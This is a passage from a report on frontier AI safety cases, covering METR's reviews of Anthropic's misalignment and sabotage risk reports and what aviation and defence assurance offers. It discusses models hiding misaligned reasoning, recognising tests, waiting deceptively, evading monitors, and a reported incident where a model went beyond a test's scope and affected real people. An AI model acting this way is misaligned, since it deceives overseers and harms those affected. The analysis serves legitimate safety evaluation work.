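| Poisoned training data adds little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical | Agree |
| Each of the other seven pathways adds little risk | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |

The final review raises three significant issues. One is that a model may not need to write down its reasoning to hide a bad motive. Anthropic had argued that a model would have to devise any effective deception without written reasoning, and thought this very unlikely. METR replied that concealment might come naturally to the model or result from training, especially if the training had penalised it for revealing misaligned thoughts.

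METR asked how much of that pressure there had been. Anthropic first answered that it was negligible, then investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. If METR had not asked, the case would still have relied on the doubtful premise that the pressure was negligible.

METR made a similar point about evaluation awareness, that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing. A good result in the alignment audit would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. The model organisms did little to settle this, because their misbehaviour was so broad and easy to trigger that catching it was unsurprising.

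The remaining significant issue is that Anthropic did not explain how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR noted that a model of that time might conceivably manage either if a company took no precautions.

Some of the minor issues concern evidence that has little to do with the claim. Anthropic counted the model's susceptibility to malicious instructions hidden in text as a sign of limited ability. METR considered the two largely unrelated, because a good engineer can still fall for a fraudulent email. METR also thought Opus 4 might do hour-long software tasks reliably with a very expensive setup, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts, but did not think this would make the model capable of sabotage.

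An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists three significant and nine minor. Some of the final issues were new, so the two organisations must have settled more than 11 of the original ones.

METR described the risk level it agreed with as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its conclusions. The difference seemed unimportant in 2025, but in its August 2026 report Anthropic changed its rating from one of these levels to the other.

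### Quiet weeks as evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic prepared a sabotage risk report for its newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments.

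METR disagreed most about how much the alignment assessment could detect. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so there could be more that nobody had found. METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic display of new abilities.

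Getting through those weeks without a major incident is good evidence that a model isn't recklessly misaligned, but almost no evidence that it isn't deceptively waiting for a better opportunity. Suppose a safe model has a 98% chance of getting through them without a major incident, and a reckless, misaligned model has only a 20% chance. The absence of an incident then favours safety by a ratio of almost five. But a misaligned model that waits might have a 95% chance, which reduces the ratio to 1.03.

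Such evidence also comes too late to justify releasing the model. Anthropic had left most of it out of the pilot so that its reasoning could also apply to later models.

### A conclusion that may be true but lacks support

In February 2026, Anthropic published a broader risk report covering several kinds of catastrophic risk. One section addressed the danger that AI could automate research and development, which Anthropic rated as very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In May, METR distinguished between whether this rating was true and whether it was well supported, and concluded that the section did not adequately support it.

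Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

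Miscounting even one survey answer can matter. Suppose a company asks 15 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and 14 say no. If the fifteenth has watched the model do a junior colleague's job for a month, their answer is better evidence than the other 14. If they don't respond and the company counts that as a "no", a reviewer can't tell that this is the person they most need to interview.

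METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes account of changes Anthropic planned to make to the section, but METR recommends its original review, which assesses the section as METR first received it.

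For someone deciding whether Opus 4.6 is dangerous today, what matters most is whether the conclusion is true, and a bad survey would be an odd reason to withdraw a safe model. But the method also matters, because Anthropic will assess its next model too. If the method produces "very low" regardless of the actual risk, it will produce the same rating when the risk is higher, and there may be no outside evidence to correct it. Some of METR's evidence also appeared only after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, so it could not have justified the release.

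METR's grading scale can blur this distinction. The severity of an issue depends on whether it changes the key conclusion, which METR may have other reasons to believe. METR called the flaws in the survey argument "significant", although it would probably have rejected the rating if it had relied on that argument. The grades for rigour and information are therefore a better guide to the quality of the case than METR's agreement with its conclusion.

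### The eight claims of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and describes the situation as of 15 July. It covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall.

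Anthropic divided misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, which is behaviour the company has already seen; unknown pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of situations; and unknown context-dependent misalignment, which only particular situations would trigger. The argument has eight claims.

| Claim | Main support | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Capability tests | The models may be better at concealment than the tests suggest |
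| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Incidents so far were concerning but not catastrophic, and showed no covert misalignment | Deliberately poor work is hard to detect |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments in training models to misbehave, knowledge of the training process, and the alignment assessment | The models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes |
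| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker forms of the evidence for Claim 3, and the number of things a model would have to get right | A rare trigger may never come up in testing |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring, and the chance to respond before harm is done | One attempt may be enough if the harm is irreversible |
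| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Safeguards, with less confidence than in Claim 5 | Anthropic relies more on Claim 3 than on stopping such a model |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Anthropic's attempt to think of every important pathway | There may be pathways that nobody has thought of |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | The difficulty of planting it unnoticed, and a lack of motive | A hostile state could have the motive and the skill |

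For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic combined three quantities, roughly as follows:

risk = P(misalignment is present) × expected harm if it is present × P(safeguards fail).

For known misalignment, the first probability is already high, so the case depends on limited harm and working safeguards. For pervasive misalignment, the case depends mostly on the first probability being very low.

Claim 1 supports all of this. Covert capabilities are a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control it. Anthropic often reasons that a problem is unlikely because nobody has seen signs of it, which is sound only if the models could not have hidden those signs. If Claim 1 is false, the models are more likely to be misaligned and the safeguards are more likely to fail.

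Suppose that pervasive misalignment has a 2% chance of being present and the safeguards then have a 30% chance of failing. The chance of both is 0.6%. If the models can hide what they are doing, the two figures might be 20% and 80%, and the chance of both is 16%. A reviewer who gives Claim 1 a 10% chance of being false should calculate

0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 16% ≈ 2.1%.

That is about three and a half times the original figure, and three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false. Time spent checking Claim 1 is probably more useful than the same time spent checking any other claim.

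For harm that Anthropic could still reverse, Claim 5 also relies on a chain of four steps, each of them probable: a misaligned model would try more than once, some attempts would happen where the company monitors, the company would detect at least one, and it would then stop the harm. If each step has a 90% chance, given the ones before, the whole chain has only a 66% chance (0.9⁴). The first step also assumes that the model does not wait for one good opportunity.

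### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The company said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change seems to reflect lower confidence more than a specific new danger. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also reports that Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about autonomous systems.

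Several things had made the old rating harder to defend. The models were more capable than Opus 4.6, and there had been an incident involving Anthropic's own Mythos 5. A hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had also made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would arise only through deliberate training.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this on 4 August. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report ten days later, and it listed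 this as a caveat to Claim 2. Known misalignment was therefore not rare in that setting, and Claim 2 depended on the consequences of that misalignment staying limited.

A single word cannot show whether the risk has risen or Anthropic has become less sure how large it is. A higher risk needs stronger safeguards, while lower confidence might need only better evidence. If Anthropic had reported a range of risk in both months, readers could have seen whether the whole range had moved or only its upper end.

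Other disclosures bear on how far to trust the safeguards. Anthropic found that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The discovery led Anthropic to revise an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, also lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

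The filters are not part of the misalignment argument, but Claims 5 and 6 also depend on safeguards operating where the company thinks they do. A test of how well a monitor works does not show whether it is switched on everywhere it should be, so an evaluator should ask for records of coverage as well as test scores.

thezvi's list also includes training in which grading put considerable pressure on the models' written reasoning. METR had raised that problem in 2025, and Anthropic had then said that it was moving away from the practice. If models learn to keep bad reasoning out of sight, clean transcripts become weaker evidence for several of the eight claims.

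### What METR made of the August report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gave METR's verdict on the eight claims. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

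Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed, which limits what readers can learn from the rating. Suppose the methods give a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is higher. A reader who was 80% sure beforehand that the risk was low should be only 84% sure after reading the rating. The report would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had described results that would have led it to a higher risk rating and shown that its tests could have produced them. METR had made a similar suggestion in 2025, which was to spell out which evidence was critical to the conclusion.

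The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report, so it is better evidence about Anthropic's argument than about the models.

METR looked at automated research in more depth. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, according to Benzinga, but the company did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The relevant threshold appears to be double the rate of progress before AI assistance.

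METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a warning is supposed to come before the danger. The disagreement over the threshold matters because the threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. If a company's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.5 to 2.5 times, it cannot rule out a doubling, and a cautious policy would treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic had also changed this threshold since its previous report, which makes the two reports harder to compare.

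Access to confidential evidence did not remove the uncertainty. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) in a personal capacity. She considers AI companies' claims about loss of control too imprecise to verify or disprove, and would rather have investigators produce and publish new evidence than audit structured cases. Anthropic's eight claims partly address her objection, because a reviewer can see which claim a new finding affects. But a finding can clearly refute "expected harm is low" only if someone has defined "low", and the same problem applies to Google DeepMind's "severe harm".

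### When limited capability stops being an argument

In 2025 Anthropic relied on the model's limited abilities, its lack of dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security. It warned that losing much of any one of these four could substantially increase the risk. By October 2026 METR's confidence depended mainly on limited ability, the factor most certain to weaken as models improve.

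The limits on models' abilities have moved quickly. According to the pilot, Opus 4 was unreliable beyond tens of minutes of independent work. In June 2026 METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR (2026) believed that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it could not use the software tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

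An argument from inability needs that upper limit. An assessor can point to things a model cannot do when it fails most of the hard tasks in a test, but if it passes most of them, the assessor knows only that its limit is higher. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had also become too easy by August, which left the company less convinced of its "low" rating for automated research. In 2025, METR had recommended that developers find ways to establish upper limits on the abilities of models that can do tasks taking tens or hundreds of hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

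Losing this evidence would weaken the rest of the case too. A clean alignment assessment and a monitoring log that shows nothing suspicious are reassuring partly because the model is not capable enough to fake the first or avoid the monitor. With a more capable model, both would be less informative, and the case would have to depend on them more. In the pilot, Anthropic expected that models in the relatively near future might be able to subvert many of its assessments and safeguards. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are already weakening.

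Anthropic could replace the lost support with evidence that would hold even for a model capable of deception. METR has suggested testing monitors against model organisms or known real incidents, and checking whether models can evade monitors while carrying out sabotage. The trials would need subtler misbehaviour than those in the pilot, because a monitor that catches obvious sabotage may still miss careful sabotage.

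Developers can also say in advance when an argument expires. Anthropic set a scope for the pilot and decided that it covered Opus 4.1 but not the later Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. A stricter scope would name a measurable threshold. For instance, the argument could lapse once a model completes half of a set of week-long tasks, or once the tests can no longer set an upper limit. If the company had no other adequate evidence by then, it could not justify a rating of "low" by pointing out that nothing had gone wrong so far. It would have to report the risk as unknown, and whoever decided on deployment would have to treat it as unknown.

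## Whether aviation and defence standards can be applied to frontier AI

Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is too limited to cause harm, it needs other evidence of safety. Aviation and defence have decades of experience producing such evidence, but their circumstances differ from those of frontier AI in at least five ways.

| | Aviation | Defence | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
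| Operating domain | Experts define it early in development | Specific to each use; includes enemy action | Often any task that a user brings |
| Hazard analysis | Structured; decides how much evidence the software needs | Structured, with a search for counter-evidence | Mostly expert workshops and a few chosen threats |
| Process evidence | Up to 71 objectives for software | Set tasks in the US; the contractor's justified choice in Britain | Little published; no agreed list of objectives |
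| Operating history | Decades of records from similar aircraft | Trials, then monitoring in service | Weeks or months for each model |
| If a case is rejected | The aircraft does not enter service | The developer fills the gap, or a named official accepts the risk | Usually the developer decides what to do |

### The argument for transfer

The argument for applying aviation and defence standards to frontier AI is that these models can cause severe harm, that systems capable of severe harm need rigorous assurance, and that established methods provide it.

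Whether a frontier model is safety-critical depends on how it is deployed. Feakins and colleagues use a common definition, under which a system is safety-critical if its failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. They think frontier models meet this definition in some settings. A model that suggests birthday messages does not, but the same model might if a chemical plant used it to set valves.

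Few people dispute the second premise, but it requires more than it seems to. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue that developers cannot make an everyday system fit for critical use just by trying harder. Extreme risks require failure rates too low for anyone to have experienced personally, and achieving them takes different development methods.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Buhl and colleagues recommended safety cases for frontier AI partly because nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles already use them. In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues replied in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that those industries' record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the techniques behind it. Without those techniques, developers would only be renaming the evidence they present at release as a "safety case".

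Feakins and colleagues mainly object that published safety cases for AI rely mostly on the developer having tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. These safety cases cover little about earlier choices, such as which dangerous material to leave out of the training data. Aircraft engines, by comparison, are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and tests such as firing birds into them are only one step. Feakins and colleagues also found a published template that supports a claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument to connect the two.

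These criticisms show that developers have not yet transferred the methods properly. They don't show that the methods would work if developers did.

### A case study with two hazards

Feakins and colleagues drew their own case in GSN to show what a fuller transfer would look like. The top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument below it addresses two hazardous events: the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it deceptively appears to share its developers' aims. For each, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

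They also show how a developer might reduce the weapons risk in steps. The training data is too large to remove everything dangerous, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Some harmful requests still get through, so the developer also trains the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. Someone in the company then has to accept the risk that remains, including any side effects of the training, such as a model that flatters its users.

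The evidence comes from published research by many groups, so the case illustrates a structure but doesn't show that any particular model is safe. A real case would also need an argument that these two events are the only ones that matter.

Their treatment of extinction is less convincing. They note that if risk is probability times severity, even a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the risk infinite. They suggest that the ALARP principle eases this problem, because a developer may stop when the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability, and ALARP would require the developer never to deploy. A regulator would do better to set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

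### Eight steps of critical engineering

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and ask which of them are difficult for AI.

| Step | Example for an autopilot | Especially difficult for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Weather, sensors, crew | General-purpose models |
| 2. State what the system must do | Hold altitude within a set range | General-purpose models |
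| 3. Analyse the hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | General-purpose models |
| 4. Write safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | General-purpose models |
| 5. Check that the requirements deal with the hazards | Consider what one faulty sensor could do | General-purpose models |
| 6. Specify how the system works | Rules for moving the control surfaces | Any learned system |
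| 7. Build it and verify it | Code reviews and tests | Any learned system |
| 8. Write the assurance case | Argue that the other steps are sufficient | |

Bloomfield and Rushby rank the last step, along with the third and fifth, as the most difficult and failure-prone for any critical system, though they name no difficulty in it that is specific to AI. The quality of an assurance case is also limited by the quality of the work it describes.

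The first five steps are hard for a general-purpose model because its makers don't know where people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to the fifth step, and sometimes also to mistakes in the first four that it failed to catch. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the effects of a single faulty sensor. If experts can miss that in an aircraft whose environment they know well, they will probably miss more in a model whose uses they don't know.

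Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers work through all the steps for a few representative applications. They also want guards outside the model, and criticise company safety frameworks for relying on adjustments to the model itself, which "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". This early 2025 criticism is now partly out of date because Anthropic's 2026 case also relies on monitoring.

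*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), a later position paper by the same authors, goes further and calls aligning opaque models "an intractable problem". It proposes that engineers assure the whole deployed system and treat the model inside it as untrusted.

### Systematic hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is hard to do well, but AI companies have obvious room to improve theirs. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that AI companies describe workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the aviation, car and rail industries use, has four stages:

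1. List the losses that would be unacceptable and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each instruction, ask whether it could be dangerous if someone fails to give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it going for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out what could cause each of these.

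Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, supervised by other models and people. One instruction is a request for a human auditor to check suspicious work. The software might never send the request, or the auditor might wrongly approve the work. The request might arrive after the code has run, or stay open so long that other requests pile up behind it.

Another instruction is to shut the agent down. Mylius found that staff might delay the shutdown because they were under pressure to finish important research and the security team lacked the authority to insist. No component fails in that scenario, so neither a search for faulty components nor a test of the model would reveal it.

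The method can require little staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in online services. Fixing these defects in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

STPA covers only the instructions in its diagram, so if the analysts leave one out, they never ask the four questions about it. Mylius examined only four unsafe actions in detail and didn't compare the results with those of a team using another method. The study is good evidence that STPA can find plausible hazards in an AI company, but it doesn't show how many more STPA finds than a workshop would.

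A separate risk analysis is useful even for a developer that already has a safety case. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that someone writing a safety case looks for the least evidence that would credibly show safety, while a risk modeller starts from each hazard and follows the paths to harm. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that a logically compelling case can hide failures nobody has examined, and they recommend using the risk model as an input to the case.

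### No bounded operating domain

The most common objection to applying aviation and defence standards to frontier AI is that a general-purpose model has no fixed operating domain, so nobody can list its hazards or test it across its whole range of use.

One reply is to assess uses instead of models. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), first issued in 2023, calls for defining an operating domain and assessing risk for each intended application. Similarly, the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

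If a developer identified 50 important uses and each assessment took four person-months, as the outside review of Google DeepMind's case did, assessing them all would take nearly 17 person-years. The real figure might be much lower, because a lot of the work would carry over from one use to the next.

A bigger problem is that the developer has to keep people within the operating domain. Trained pilots fly airliners, but anyone can ask a chatbot for something its developer never intended. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving an operating domain from data instead of having experts write it. A chatbot's logs might reveal uses that the experts had overlooked, but they cannot show what a determined attacker will try next. The reply therefore works best for agents inside a company, where the developer controls who uses them and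 what the agents can access.

### No specification of behaviour

Engineers normally verify software against a specification, but developers discover much of what a frontier model can do only after training it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that there is often no agreed right answer to test against. Developers then try to show instead that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces, though these may never have been certified themselves.

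Developers can still specify what the whole system must never do. "The agent cannot send files outside the company" is a clear requirement, and engineers can enforce it through network controls, without understanding the model. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with a nuclear reactor, which operators can keep safe by watching a few temperatures, pressures and flows.

The strongest requirements make an accident physically impossible. A civil reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material, which is a better argument than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Similarly, an agent with no network connection cannot send anything over the network, though it might still persuade a person to do so.

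Many of the tasks people want a model to do are harder to guard, because ordinary software can check whether a program passes its tests but not whether a strategy memo gives subtly bad advice. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking such work will probably require more AI, so the checker must be assured too.

### A model that works against the test

The most serious objection to applying aviation and defence standards to frontier AI is that a model, unlike an aircraft engine, might behave better because it is being tested. This possibility weakens the evidence from every test the model can recognise.

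Defence evaluators are used to opponents who adapt, and nuclear engineers define a "design basis threat", a description of the attacker a plant must withstand. An AI developer could treat its own model as that attacker. The developer might assume, for instance, that the model will try to steal code, has learned how the monitors work and can program as well as the company's best engineer. The assurance case would then have to show that the safeguards would still work.

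That approach removes the need to prove that the model has good intentions, but the developer still has to decide how capable an attacker to assume. If its tests can no longer establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, it may assume too weak an attacker. Safety engineers also have less experience with this kind of decision than proposals to apply their standards to AI suggest. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and moving from one to the other has been difficult.

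### A model that changes within months

Airliner software stays the same after certification unless its maker seeks approval for a change. AI developers keep retraining their models and giving them new tools, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know that the model has changed. If a three-month review starts when a model is released and the model is replaced after four months, the review is useful for only one month.

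The established industries don't treat a safety case as finished at release either, which partly answers this objection. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends updating an AI system's list of hazards in response to near misses, odd behaviour and shifts in test results. Lee and colleagues describe proposals to link each claim in a safety case to live measurements, so that a bad reading shows which part of the argument needs attention.

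Software can find the claims that a change affects, but it cannot determine whether the old evidence still supports them. After retraining, a developer may have to repeat nearly all its tests, because nobody yet has a reliable way to show which behaviour the training left unchanged.

### Cotra's alternative: produce the evidence first

Cotra doubts that verification is the right job for outsiders yet. In September 2026 she wrote that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse", because the science of loss of control is too young. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may have learned to game it.

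She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, choosing questions that bear on the risk, finding creative ways to answer them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She expects three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI could help set standards. Readers could judge whether the investigators were any good, which they cannot do from a verdict alone.

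Cotra thinks the whole industry will probably need internationally enforced standards, but that nobody can write good ones without first knowing what companies do now and how well it works. Aviation's history somewhat supports her view, since its methods grew out of long experience and a lot of data.

Investigators may end up having to prove that a system is dangerous, when the developer ought to be proving that it is safe. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to outside evaluation in general on these grounds, calling it "a complete reversal of the burden of proof". Cotra's proposal can avoid this if missing evidence counts against the developer. Investigators also need a safety case to see which claims matter most, and reviewers need the investigators' findings to check the safety case against.

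### Will developers write such cases at all?

Even if the methods work, developers may not use them to a high standard. Mylius cites Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance cases because securing their models and dealing with scheming are so hard.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming and wants enough evidence to lower that to one in 1,000. The odds of scheming would have to fall from 1:4 to about 1:1,000, so the evidence must be about 250 times as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. Passing a test provides almost none of that evidence if nearly every scheming model would pass it too.

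Competition makes it less likely that a company will wait for better evidence. If it pauses for two years, its rivals probably won't, and managers at each company may believe that the world is safer with their own company in the lead. Some evidence suggests that companies will accept some delay, since Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed part of their training after a series of incidents in 2026. But slowing part of training delays a company much less than stopping until an assurance case is complete.

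This pessimism is a reason to ask companies for something less ambitious than a safety case. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends that companies publish the evidence about their current and near-future risk, and warns that publishing only safety cases would have "bad epistemic effects". A company that has to argue that its model is safe has a reason to play down evidence that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so the complaint applies only to bad safety cases.

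Whether a company writes a risk report or a safety case may matter less than what happens when the evidence is poor. A company can honestly report that the risk is high and release the model anyway. A failed safety case gives a clearer reason to stop, but it will only prevent the release if someone has the power to block it.

### What transfers now and what needs new science

The practices that transfer most readily don't require anyone to understand how the model works. A developer can already define the exact system and its uses, keep a log of hazards, record which version each test applies to and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. It can also restrict what an agent can access. Mylius suggests starting STPA with one or two people and a single threat, and thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks.

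Other elements need research that aviation and defence have not done. Bloomfield and Rushby say AI testing lacks theories that take an evaluator "from something measured to something useful", such as from a model's test scores to its behaviour over a year of real work. Developers also need tests that stay informative when a model detects that it is being tested, ways to tell which results still hold after a model is retrained, and trustworthy checks on work too complex for ordinary software to assess.

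Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. They think developers will struggle to give such guarantees for today's opaque models, and call for research into AI that engineers can prove is safe. Until such AI exists, the established methods can support a claim about a coding agent on a sealed network much better than a claim about the same model open to the public.

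## Who checks the argument in aviation and defence

A flaw in a safety case does no harm if someone finds it in time and can keep the system out of service. Aviation and defence divide this work among regulators, company engineers, consultants and military officers. Several such people had a duty to check the Boeing 737 MAX and the Nimrod, but their checks did not stop either aircraft from flying with fatal flaws.

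### Four things a checker needs

Independence means the checker's pay, career and reputation don't depend on a favourable answer. Competence means the checker knows enough about the system and about safety arguments to recognise a serious flaw. Access means the checker can see the evidence itself, including unfavourable results, and question the people who produced it. Authority to refuse means the system stays out of service until the checker agrees or someone more senior openly takes over the decision.

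Suppose the refinery could ask any of four people to check its drone's safety case, and each lacks one of these things.

| Checker | What is missing | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The head of the drone project, who can cancel the flights | Independence | Talks himself into accepting a braking distance that is slightly too long |
| A fire inspector who can close the site but has never worked with drones | Competence | Doesn't think of a flight computer that runs but steers wrongly |
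| An aviation inspector who can forbid the flights but sees only a summary | Access | Never learns that every braking trial took place on a calm day |
| An outside drone expert who sees everything and advises the site manager | Authority to refuse | Reports the steering fault, and the manager flies the drone anyway |

An organisation can divide the four requirements among several people, but then the person who finds a flaw has to report it to the person who can refuse. If an expert has an 80% chance of finding a flaw, a 50% chance of passing it on and an 80% chance of persuading the manager, the chance of stopping the drone is 32%.

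### How the FAA delegates its checking

An American manufacturer needs a certificate from the FAA before it can sell a new type of aircraft, but its own employees do most of the checking. Four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

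The FAA has relied on delegation for more than 50 years, and other countries' authorities delegate too. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA has too few staff to repeat their work. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so delegation is compatible with a very good safety record. The FAA is supposed to delegate the low-risk, well-understood parts of a design and stay directly involved in anything new or safety-critical.

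In 2005 the FAA introduced Organization Designation Authorization, a programme that lets an experienced company appoint and manage the people who act for the agency. Previously the FAA had appointed individual engineers itself, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives, known as authorised representatives. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them, and its managers and advisers handled most of their communication with the agency's specialists. The specialists therefore had fewer questions to answer, but were also less likely to hear about a problem.

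The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and six were senior engineers. Each engineer oversaw about 62 representatives. Even with no other duties, an engineer would have had less than four working days a year for each one.

### What investigators found about the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically in certain conditions and relied on a single sensor.

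In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated that too.

In 2015, one of Boeing's representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

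Four representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA. Not all of these omissions broke a rule, because representatives often had no duty to pass such information on.

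The representatives had the competence and the access, but their independence was doubtful. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

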